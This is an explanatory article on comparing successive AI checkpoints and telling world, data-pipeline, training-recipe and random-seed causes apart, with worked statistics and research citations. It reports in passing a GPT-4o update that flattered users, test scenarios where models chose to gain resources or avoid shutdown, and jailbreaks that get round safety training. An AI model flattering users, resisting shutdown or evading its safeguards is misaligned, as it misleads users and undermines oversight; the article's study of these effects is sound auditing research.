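# Telling changes in the world from changes in the model when comparing successive AI checkpoints

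## What changes inside a model when it is retrained, and what can cause it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, typically billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Developers usually update a model after its first training, using newer text, feedback from users or a revised method, and each time they save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Further training alters the weights, so two checkpoints will differ internally. Comparing them to find out what changed is called model diffing. The newer model may only have learned more recent news, or it may also have a new tone or favour different outcomes when it gives advice. Those changes in tone or advice may be due to events in the world, the developer's choices or chance.

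### One assistant, two checkpoints

Suppose a company retrains an assistant every month, and an auditor has the March and April checkpoints. The auditor also has a probe set, which is a fixed collection of inputs. This one contains 200 questions about one country's election commission, such as who appoints its members, how it counts postal votes, and whether it handled the last recount well. As the model processes a question, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. These vary with the question, even though the model's weights stay the same. The model's representation of the 200 questions at a given layer is the pattern of activations they produce there.

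Single entries in that list rarely have one clean meaning. One neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of research on model internals. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons, most often for a direction: a set of multipliers, one for each number in the list. Multiply every activation by its multiplier, add up the products, and the total measures how strongly the direction is present. If the total tends to be high when an input involves one recognisable concept, the direction is a feature. Say the auditor has one that stands for distrust of officials. With $h(x)$ for the activations on question $x$, $v$ for the direction and $P$ for the probe set, the average strength of the feature is

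$$s = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} v \cdot h(x)$$

In March $s$ was 1.2, and in April it is 1.9.

That measures something inside the model, and whether it affects behaviour needs a separate test. The usual test is steering, which means suppressing or amplifying the feature while the model runs and seeing how the answers change. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives an example close to the election commission. It compares Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and identifies a feature in Qwen that it names "Chinese Communist Party alignment". When the feature was suppressed, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. When it was amplified, Qwen produced strongly pro-government statements. Amplifying a Llama feature for American exceptionalism brought out assertions of American superiority, but suppressing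 it had no notable effect, so Llama's ordinary answers on the subject may not depend on it much. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction which steers a behaviour may be only one of several internal representations of the concept. The auditor's 1.9 measures one representation of distrust, and others could have changed differently.

Passing the steering test does not show where a feature came from. Anthropic says the method finds features that one model has and the other lacks, but "it does not determine their origin".

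### What caused the change

The most natural explanation for the rise from 1.2 to 1.9 is an event in the world. Perhaps the commission miscounted a district in March, and weeks of newspaper coverage went into the April training data. This is a world change, a term that also covers shifts in language and in who uses the assistant.

Now suppose that the commission did nothing unusual, but the company's web crawler began collecting a group of hostile blogs, or a new quality filter removed the commission's own website. That is a pipeline change, but it gives the training process much the same input as a change in the commission's behavior would, which is more critical text. Even people who study the text directly can mistake one kind of change for the other. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tracked three large collections of web text year by year and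 found that the sharpest shift in subject matter fell in 2017 in all three. The most likely reason is that Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage that year. The number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

The training recipe, meaning everything the developer chooses apart from the data, can shift a model's behavior without any new training text. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how this happened at Cursor, a company that trains its coding assistant, Composer, on users' reactions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and there was no penalty for asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Composer began to ask more and edit less, which an outsider could easily have mistaken for caution, until the developers noticed and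 changed the reward.

Chance can also make a retrained model differ from the last one. Training starts from random numbers and goes through the data in a random order, and even the hardware adds small variations. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) therefore treats a checkpoint as one random draw from the checkpoints that the same data and settings could have produced. Differences between these checkpoints can matter for safety. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that separate training runs on the same data left models open to noticeably different jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training.

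Real updates tend to mix these causes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was markedly more sycophantic than the previous one. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Even with the training records and both models, OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part".

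### What moved

Suppose the auditor learns that the cause was the miscount in March. The miscount could still have changed the model in different ways. The assistant may have new knowledge, such as which district got the count wrong. It may have new habits of style and format, such as ending every answer about public bodies with a paragraph of criticism. Or its values may have drifted, meaning a lasting change in what it favours or pursues given the same facts. To test for value drift, the auditor has to supply the facts. The auditor might state in the prompt that the count was correct and that a court confirmed it, and then ask for a letter urging local officials to ignore the result. If the March checkpoint consistently declines and the April checkpoint consistently writes the letter, news about a miscount is a poor explanation, since the prompt has ruled a miscount out.

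*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" for something close to values in this sense: a model's stable tendencies to refuse dangerous requests, accept correction or shutdown, and pass up chances to expand its own influence.

Style is the easiest of these changes to notice and can draw attention away from the rest. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone, and their hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Style and judgement also do not always change together. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score 40 decisions of American presidents and 15 imaginary reforms twice a day for 30 days. When Mistral changed its service midway, the comments on the scores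 became three to four times longer and the scores became milder. For five days, Claude Opus 5's scores shifted towards zero while its comments stayed the same length as usual. It is hard to say whether either shift involved a change in values, because a score for a policy's long-run effect combines beliefs about consequences with a view of what counts as good, and a drift towards zero could just reflect a habit of hedging.

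A change in the world can cause a change in a model's values, so people who worry about a retrained model are mistaken when they treat the two as alternatives, as they often do. For example, training on weeks of reporting about the miscount could teach the assistant a fact and also make it more willing to help people defy the commission when the commission is right.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports experimental support for this mechanism. The researchers took an open model, Llama-2-13b, and trained it further on news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the new version gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time when they compared it with the original in Chinese. This shows that a modest amount of text can change a model's answers about institutions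 and leaders. It doesn't show whether the model's beliefs or its leanings changed, because a model that has absorbed favorable claims about a government will speak well of it even if its leanings are the same.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measures something closer to values. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI systems. They then gave the models scenarios with an aligned and a misaligned option, the latter often a way to gain resources or avoid shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned option 45% of the time. With most of the discussion of AI removed, the figure was 31%. With extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, making up about 1% of the training data, it was 9%, and with a similar amount about AI systems that behave badly,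 it was 51%. The rise to 51% is the weak part of the evidence, because it disappeared on questions for which the researchers had generated no matching documents, and after further safety training that model did better than the ordinary one. The improvement from good examples persisted in both tests. The researchers changed the text deliberately, so this is a pipeline change, but an ordinary web crawl would have collected similar text if journalists and novelists had spent a few years writing more kindly about AI.

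### When the instrument changed

In the example so far, we have assumed that something in the model changed. But the formula for $s$ has three inputs, and only the activations $h(x)$ come from the model under study. If the auditor added thirty questions about the recount to the April probe set, $s$ could rise even if the model had not changed.

Smaller changes matter too. In Vasilyev's experiment, the two runs on each day used the same order of items, but the order changed from day to day. On a scale from −5 to +5, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributed this extra difference mostly to the reordering, because one more day of news could hardly change the verdict on a decision made years ago.

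Many studies use a second AI model to grade the answers, and the grader may change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that was strong in eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June, even though the protocol was identical and the grader was the same named version of GPT-4o. According to the paper, the only plausible explanation is an unannounced update to GPT-4o.

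The direction $v$ has the same problem. Researchers usually get their features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, or from a crosscoder, which learns one shared dictionary for two or more models. These networks also have random starting points. When Anthropic's researchers repeated their comparison five times, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. An auditor who trains a new dictionary each month could therefore find a feature one month and miss it the next, even though the model still has it.

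Kaplan compares the remedy to checking that a laboratory scale gives the same reading for the same object twice before trusting it. The equivalent is a null test, in which researchers draw two independent samples of answers from one unchanged model and confirm that the measured difference is about zero. An imperfect grader's biases largely cancel if the grader stays the same before and after the update. When prompts or software have to change, researchers can measure the effect, as *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) did for AI models that review research papers. Changes to the instructions or the surrounding software moved a given model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between older and newer versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

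### Continued training and retraining from scratch

"Retraining" can mean continued training, in which the company further adjusts the weights of an existing checkpoint, or retraining from scratch, in which it starts again from random weights. Continued training is cheaper, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) lists less need for full retraining as a main benefit of methods that update a model as new information arrives. Jackson and colleagues can release a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o fell between the two procedures. OpenAI starts from a pretrained base model and puts it through new rounds of training on example answers and reward signals, so a new release can be built from the same base model as the previous release rather than from the previous release itself.

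Whether the auditor can apply the March direction $v$ directly in April depends on whether the April model was trained from the March checkpoint. The order of a model's internal dimensions is arbitrary, because shuffling them consistently throughout the network leaves every output unchanged. A model that continues from the March checkpoint keeps its order, at least roughly, so $v$ is a reasonable place to start. If the April model was instead trained from scratch, its dimensions would be arranged differently, and the multipliers in $v$ would apply to unrelated numbers. The auditor would first have to match the two models' features, and errors in the matching can look like changes in the model.

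Two checkpoints that share an ancestor can still have different values. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their examples of good behavior by adding them only in the last 10% of base training, so a fairly short period of late training can change what a model chooses.

### Why evaluations go out of date

Safety testing mostly assumes that a model stays the same after it is tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, has it evaluated and deploys it. The result then applies until the next update, even if the assistant remembers a user's name or looks up documents. These add text to the input, which can change an answer but doesn't change the weights. Under continual learning, the weights change during use,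 so users soon have a different model from the one that passed. One of the article's hypothetical cases is a coding assistant whose users push back when it refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, and the updates reward whatever satisfies them, so over thousands of conversations the assistant refuses less, even though no one has attacked it.

As of mid-2026 this was still mostly a prospect for large models, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes the current generation as largely static. But ordinary updates and retirements are enough to make an audit out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four commercial models for bias in investment decisions in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third model from the route that the audit used. The fourth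 was still available under the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its former size. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, which is as long as the gap between Facchini's two rounds of testing.

Repeating every test after every update is expensive. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification, more than the computing time, because the benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one particular set of weights. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a continually trained model, adds that evaluating such a system requires establishing what changed from the starting checkpoint as well as measuring final scores, and that the damage may be in abilities the chosen benchmarks do not cover.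 Comparing the checkpoints' internals might narrow the search for such damage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would like auditors to be able to ask "did this safety-relevant feature survive the last million updates?", but in January 2026 it judged that no mature method could answer that question.

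## Why can two checkpoints alone not reveal the cause?

Even if better tools for reading a model's internals let the auditor list every feature that differs between the March and April checkpoints, the list would not show why any of them changed. The auditor would have only one observed difference for each feature, and at least four things could have contributed to it.

### One difference, several unknowns

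Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, write a trained model as $\theta(D;\lambda)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the training data and $\lambda$ for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They leave out randomness to keep the notation simple. An auditor has to put it back, so let

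$$\theta = T(D, R, \varepsilon), \qquad y = m(\theta, P)$$

where $T$ is the training process, $R$ is the recipe and $\varepsilon$ is everything random, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The measurement $m$ takes a checkpoint and a probe set $P$ and returns a number. The average strength of the distrust feature is one such measurement. If the auditor uses the same probe set in both months, the observed change is

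$$\Delta = m\big(T(D_1,R_1,\varepsilon_1),P\big) - m\big(T(D_0,R_0,\varepsilon_0),P\big) = d + r + i + e$$

with 0 for March and 1 for April. The data effect $d$ is what new data would do on average under the old recipe, and the recipe effect $r$ is what the new recipe would do on average with the old data. The interaction $i$ is whatever extra change appears when both are new, and $e$ is the luck of the two runs.

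The distrust feature rose by 0.7. If $d$ is 0.7 and the other terms are zero, the April text caused the whole rise. If $r$ is 0.7 and the others are zero, the text had no effect. Or $d$ could be 1.5 and $r$ could be −0.8, in which case the new recipe suppressed about half of the data's effect. All three possibilities fit the observation exactly.

Measuring more features doesn't solve the problem, because each feature adds one equation and four new unknowns. The pattern across features can make one explanation more plausible. For instance, if only features about elections moved, a change in the learning rate seems an unlikely cause. But that inference relies on knowing what learning rates usually do, which the two checkpoints alone can't show.

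The data effect also combines changes in the world with changes in the data pipeline, so even an auditor who knew that $d$ was 0.7 could not tell whether the election commission or the web crawler caused it.

This problem also affects small models. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give a two-variable example in which a fixed model predicts $Y$ as $\phi X$. In one case, $X$ causes $Y$, and the average of $X$ moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. In the other, $Y$ causes $X$, and the average of $Y$ moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. The model's expected squared error changes by $(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$ in both cases. If $\phi = 0.5$ and the average goes from 0 to 2, the error rises by 1 in both, so one cannot tell which variable moved from the rise alone, without knowing how the data were generated.

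### A dataset fixes a distribution over models

The term $e$ needs more care than the others, because it affects what "the effect of the data" means at all. Training data attribution is the study of how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. Its classical definition of the influence of an example $z$ is

$$m(\theta(D)) - m(\theta(D \setminus z))$$

that is, the measurement after training on everything minus the measurement after training without $z$. This assumes that each dataset leads to one model.

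Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, drop that assumption. Like *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, they treat a checkpoint as a random draw. They draw it from a probability distribution over trained models, written $\mu_D$, which the dataset determines. The influence of an example is then the difference between the distribution of the measurement with the example and the distribution without it. Researchers can compare the two distributions' averages, variances, or whole shapes, and this choice can change which example ranks as most influential. In a small regression task, the example whose removal most changed the average prediction was not the one whose removal most changed the distribution. Removing that second example moved the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. With images of handwritten digits, the researchers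 also found examples that had a large effect on the variance but a small one on the average.

The distribution also depends on the recipe, so the March checkpoint is one draw from $\mu_{D_0,R_0}$ and the April checkpoint is one draw from $\mu_{D_1,R_1}$. If the April text did not change the model's average attitude to election officials but made individual runs vary far more around it, the auditor's single pair might show a sharp rise, a sharp fall or no change. The auditor could not tell from any of these results that the spread had grown.

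The same view helps explain why earlier researchers found that attribution methods predict badly what happens when someone removes a single example and retrains. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that the methods may be fine, because removing one example from a large dataset barely moves the distribution, and it takes many runs to detect the movement through the noise. A month of new text is a much bigger change, so it should be easier to detect, but how much easier depends on how much results vary between runs, which can be a lot. In the models that Chang and colleagues trained, chance in the two stages of training accounted for about half of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded.

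*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the mistake that follows from ignoring this. The researchers had been scoring one recipe, scoring another, and concluding that the lower score meant a worse recipe. That conclusion is sound only if the first recipe would get the same score when run again, which they had never checked. The way to check is a null comparison, in which researchers repeat one recipe, changing only the seed, and measure how much the scores vary.

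### Training the missing models

Separating the causes requires training models that the company never released. The simplest experiment covers four combinations: old data with the old recipe, new data with the old recipe, old data with the new recipe, and new data with the new recipe. Each combination needs several runs with different seeds. The March and April checkpoints provide one run each for the first and last combinations, and none for the other two.

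Off-the-shelf models are poorly suited to isolating a cause because, as *DataDecide* (2025) points out, they differ in data, optimizer and modelling decisions all at once. *DataDecide* instead trained new models on 25 collections of text to compare the collections directly. Studies that vary both the data and the training recipe, with some repetition, are harder to find, but *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) includes a small one. It trained small language models on more or less diverse text at a high or low learning rate, and ran one of the four combinations twice with different seeds. The two runs had similar overall scores on 238 prompts, but the remaining differences were not negligible compared with the effects being measured. The paper also warns that matching overall scores do not prove that a combination is stable. Because the experiment repeated only one combination, it gives little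 idea of the noise in the other three.

If the April model was trained further from the March checkpoint, the March checkpoint is the wrong baseline. April has had more training as well as different training, and the extra steps could change the model whatever text they used. The cell for old data and the old recipe should contain the March checkpoint after further training on text from the earlier period, in the same amount as April's additional training. This model is a matched control, which gets the same amount and form of training without the suspected cause.

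Splitting the data effect into world and pipeline takes more cells. The company could put the April crawl through the March filters to see how much the new filters matter. Nobody can rerun April without the miscount, but a researcher can edit the text. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for choosing test questions, finding the training documents that seem relevant to them, modifying those documents, and retraining a checkpoint on the altered batches. Here, the auditor would correct the count in the stories. This would work only as well as the search for relevant documents, and Nadkarni and colleagues found that existing search methods did not fully account for a model's abilities and biases. Some of the miscount's influence would probably survive in articles that the search missed.

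### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. Each is an average score for some trait, such as distrust of officials, over a very large number of runs.

| | Old data | New data | Effect of new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old recipe** | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| **New recipe** | 13 | 22 | 9 |
| **Effect of new recipe** | 3 | 6 | |

The total change, from 10 to 22, is 12. There is no single data effect. New data add 6 points under the old recipe and 9 under the new one, and the interaction is the gap between them:

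$$i = 22 - 16 - 13 + 10 = 3$$

In the earlier notation $d = 6$, $r = 3$ and $i = 3$.

An auditor with two checkpoints sees only the 10 and the 22, which would fit many different values in the table's two empty cells. If the new data alone gave 22 and the new recipe alone gave 10, the data would account for the whole 12-point increase. If those values were swapped, the recipe would account for it. If each change alone gave 10, the increase would come entirely from combining them.

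The auditor also has only noisy estimates of the 10 and the 22. If runs within a cell have a standard deviation of 4, the difference between one old run and one new run has a standard error of $4\sqrt{2}$, or about 5.7, so an observed change of 6 or 18 would be unremarkable when the true change is 12.

With all four cells and $n$ runs in each, the auditor can average the two data effects, which gives 7.5. This is the mean of the two new-data cells minus the mean of the two old-data cells, and its standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The interaction adds and subtracts all four cell means at full weight, so its standard error is twice as large:

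$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{data}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With one run per cell, the standard errors are 4 for the data effect and 8 for the interaction. With four runs per cell, or sixteen in total, they fall to 2 and 4. Sixteen runs are enough to establish that the data mattered, since the estimated effect of 7.5 is almost four standard errors from zero, but far too few to establish that the interaction exists. For the interaction estimate of 3 to reach two standard errors, the auditor would need 29 runs per cell, or 116 in total.

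This is a general difficulty in statistics. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) starts from the same doubling of the standard error. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error is a quarter as large, so compensating requires 16 times the sample. In the invented example, the interaction is smaller still, and the required sample is 25 times as large.

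The formulas assume equal scatter in every cell. Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that data can change the scatter as well as the average, so a careful auditor would estimate the scatter separately for each cell, which again takes more runs.

### Do data and recipe interact in practice?

The auditor can skip one of the missing cells and add the effects only if interactions are negligible, and Wang and colleagues found a case where they were not. They trained a small model of 125 million parameters on DCLM, a large collection of web text, and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. They used two similar, commonly chosen learning rates and three seeds for each combination. The original collection gave the better model at the lower rate, but the stricter version did at the slightly higher rate. In a four-cell table, the data effect would be positive in one row and negative in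 the other, and the average of the two could be close to zero even though the choice of data mattered in both.

Their explanation uses a single training step. For learning rate $\eta$, the change in the model's error on test text is approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\, a(D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, b(D)$$

where $a(D)$ measures how well the training text pulls the model towards the test text and $b(D)$ reflects the curvature of the error along that pull. Both depend on the data, and the learning rate multiplies both. At small rates the first term dominates and the dataset with the larger $a$ wins. At larger rates the second term can reverse the order. Data and recipe enter as a product, so there is no reason to expect their effects to add up neatly.

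Changes within a recipe seem to combine better, at least in small models. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a small model's architecture and optimizer, using the same data throughout and two seeds for each combination. The change with the largest effect lowered the model's prediction error by 0.098 on average. Adding one change altered the benefit of another by at most about 0.024, if more complicated interactions are negligible. But even modest interactions can mislead someone who tests a change in only one configuration. One of the five changes, a gate on the attention layers, lowered the error by 0.019 when added to the plain model but had no detectable effect when averaged over the other combinations.

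Both studies measured prediction error, and it is unclear how far their results apply to traits such as distrust or sycophancy. Interactions seem likely for those traits too, since the GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked promising, and the resulting model was sycophantic.

That update also shows how quickly the number of training runs grows. A full experiment on just its three known changes would have eight combinations, and four runs of each would make 32 training runs. A fractional design needs fewer runs because it tests only a balanced selection of the combinations. Sengupta used one to test 16 of 32 possible combinations. However, some effects then become impossible to tell apart, no matter how many times one repeats the runs. With three changes and half the combinations, the effect of the fresher data would be inseparable from the interaction between the memory changes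 and the new reward signal, which would leave the auditor with nearly the same problem as before.

Skipping the repeats is also risky. Sengupta first estimated the noise from a single run of each combination, using a standard method that assumes most effects are zero. This estimate put the standard deviation between runs at about 0.020. The repeated runs gave 0.0036, and several effects that had looked like noise turned out to be real.

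### Dividing the change between causes

One way to estimate how much of the 12-point gain came from the data is to switch the causes one at a time, but the answer depends on the order, which is arbitrary. If the data change first, the score goes from 10 to 16 to 22, so each cause gets 6 points. If the recipe changes first, the score goes from 10 to 13 to 22, so the recipe gets 3 and the data get 9.

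The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages each cause's contribution over all the orders. The data get $(6+9)/2 = 7.5$ and the recipe gets $(6+3)/2 = 4.5$. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, applied it to attributing change and list four properties in its favor. The shares add up to the total, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, causes that always contribute equally get equal shares, and the shares for a sum of two measurements are the sums of the separate shares. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties.

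The Shapley value still requires the missing cells, which are the two models that nobody trained. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) works out the split between a changed mechanism and changed inputs. Its formula contains two observed terms and two counterfactual ones that correspond to the missing cells: the new mechanism with the old inputs, and the old mechanism with the new inputs. Using a fixed order reduces the number of combinations to estimate. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares the Shapley value with attribution along a causal path, where this number grows linearly with the number of causes instead of doubling with each one. For data and recipe, a fixed order would remove the need for one of the two missing cells, but the auditor would have to defend the choice of order.

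The even split can also hide which changes a company must undo to get the old behaviour back. In the table where neither change does anything alone and the combination adds 12 points, the Shapley value assigns 6 to each change. It assigns the same values when each change adds 6 points whether or not the other is present. The company can undo either change in the first case but must undo both in the second. In the original example, the Shapley value assigns 4.5 points to the recipe, but restoring the old recipe would lower the score by 6, from 22 to 16. The four cell means are more useful than the split, and anyone who reports the split should report them too.

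Biologists have argued about this for decades in connection with genes and environment. According to *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), it is widely accepted that when causes are entangled in a single case, it makes no sense to credit either one in particular, although the paper proposes a definition of causal importance meant to cover single cases as well as populations. *Diversity and its causes* recounts the geneticist Richard Lewontin's point that, in populations, any division of variation between genes and environment depends on the mix of genes and environments in the sample. Likewise, the 7.5 points hold for one pair of datasets and one pair of recipes, and the split could be quite different for next month's update.

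*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) notes that attribution by retraining is useful for learning what data contribute to the general learning process rather than to a specific model. The four-cell experiment has a similar limit, because it measures what the April data and recipe tend to produce. If the April checkpoint the company released came from an unlucky training run, the experiment can show that the checkpoint is unusual for its cell, but the averages do not explain the part of its score that is due to bad luck.

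### Published methods and what they assume

Several published methods trace a change in an average, or in a model's performance, to parts of a shift in the data. They don't require training a grid of models because they address a different kind of change.

Budhathoki and colleagues start with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly cause which. They use it to break the joint distribution of the variables into separate mechanisms, one for each variable given its causes. They then swap old mechanisms for new ones and compute Shapley values to divide the overall change among the mechanisms. Applied to American census data from 1994, the method attributed most of the difference in average income between men and women to the mechanism that links education to occupation. The method assumes that the graph is right and stays the same, and that mechanisms can change independently. Data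 that cannot determine the graph cannot determine the Shapley values. Sampling also creates a problem similar to seed noise, because two samples from the same distribution will usually give slightly different estimated mechanisms, and an unwary user will attribute change to a mechanism that never changed. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still describes the method as starting from "a correctly assumed causal graph".

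Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to the performance of a fixed model. In one test, they trained a model on data from hospitals in the American Midwest to predict deaths in intensive care, then applied it to hospitals in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the difference in age. When they added older patients and retrained the model, the loss of performance shrank by 36.6%, which is some evidence that the method had found a real cause. They assume that the causal graph is known, that every variable is observed, that shifts happen independently, and that anything that occurs in the new setting could also have occurred in the old one (overlap). Some later variants need fewer assumptions. *ShapShift* (2026) mentions one that requires only a division of the variables into two groups instead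 of a full graph.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) use a method that needs no graph but gives a coarser answer. They separate a change in the inputs from a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs, and they measure the second change only on inputs that are common in both settings. A model that predicted employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They attribute about 6.3 points of the drop to people with the same characteristics having different chances of a job in the two states. The method fails if the two settings have no inputs in common. Economists have used a similar method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, since 1973 (*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, 2024).

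None of these three methods compares two versions of a model. Budhathoki and colleagues explain a change in the data themselves and test no predictive model. Zhang and colleagues and Cai and colleagues apply a fixed model to different data, whereas the auditor runs different models on a fixed probe set. The auditor's causal graph is fairly clear: the world and the pipeline produce the data, and the data, recipe and seed produce the checkpoint. The difficulty is a lack of observations. Zhang and colleagues estimate a missing combination by reweighting the patients they have, so that a sample from one region resembles a mixture of the two. An auditor with one March checkpoint and one April checkpoint has nothing to reweight. The overlap assumption also fails, because no March run used the April recipe.

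Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, come closer to the auditor's position because they compare an old model with a replacement trained on shifted data. They prove an upper limit on how much the error on the original kind of data can change. The limit is a sum of terms, including one for how far the inputs have moved and one for how far the two models' outputs differ. They assume that the correct answer to any given input has stayed the same, so the result does not cover news that changes an answer, such as a miscount. Because the sum is only an upper limit, a large term need not have contributed much to the actual change. They read a large gap between the models' outputs as a sign of unstable fine-tuning or aggressive settings, but new data or an unlucky seed could produce the same gap.

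## How much changes when only the random seed changes?

The random seed is a number that usually determines both a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In null comparisons, where only the seed differs, models tend to get similar average scores on standard benchmarks. They agree much less on individual questions, social biases and refusals, which matter more to an auditor looking for value drift.

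### Similar scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which is the same kind of data as the training data but kept aside for testing. Arbitrary details such as the seed then determine which model it produces. The researchers ran stress tests, each checking for one particular behaviour, on systems for images, medical scans, health records and language. Models that differed only in their seed scored about the same on held-out data but could behave very differently on the stress tests. Different runs could pick up different faulty shortcuts, whereas a fault that came from the data alone should have appeared in every run.

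In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained Google's language model BERT 25 times. On a test of matching pronouns to people in various occupations, accuracy was steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. But gender bias, measured as the correlation between the model's leanings on 60 occupations and the actual share of men and women in those jobs, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Some of the spread came from a later training stage, but much of it came from pretraining. Anyone who had compared a run at 0.1 with a run at 0.7 would have reported a large rise in bias that was due only to chance.

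Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that generate text, adding 45 runs to the existing Pythia models to make ten at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was again consistent, but the individual answers of two runs agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models this small guess a lot, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Two of the ten runs at the largest size went wrong during training and finished clearly worse than the rest. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) picked out the same two by comparing the probabilities that the finished models assign to text. A null comparison with only two or three runs could easily miss occasional failures like these, or one could dominate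 the comparison.

The random seed may matter less in larger models. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) found that, in the PolyPythias runs, training randomness affected predictions less as model size increased. Still, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by 0.5 points on an average of several tasks and by 1.6 points on a grammar benchmark. The paper tested an extra stage of training, whose apparent effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so researchers using only one seed could have concluded that the stage helped or that it hurt.

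### Which prompts fail, and how often

The most detailed measurements concern refusals. Chang and colleagues started from 75 pretrained models with one billion parameters each, three runs for each of 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a collection of text together with its filtering and mixing, so it corresponds to $D$ in the earlier notation, not the training recipe $R$. They made two versions of each model with the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, for a total of 150 models. Each of these answered 3,212 prompts that it should have refused, 20 times per prompt, and another AI model judged which answers were refusals. A model's profile is the list of its non-refusal rates on all the prompts.

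Two models from the same pretraining run had profiles that correlated at 0.984 on average, where 1 would mean that the rates rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was 0.811 for two pretraining runs on the same data and 0.779 for models that differed in both the run and the data recipe. This order held for all 25 data recipes. Changing the run lowered the correlation more than five times as much as also changing the data did.

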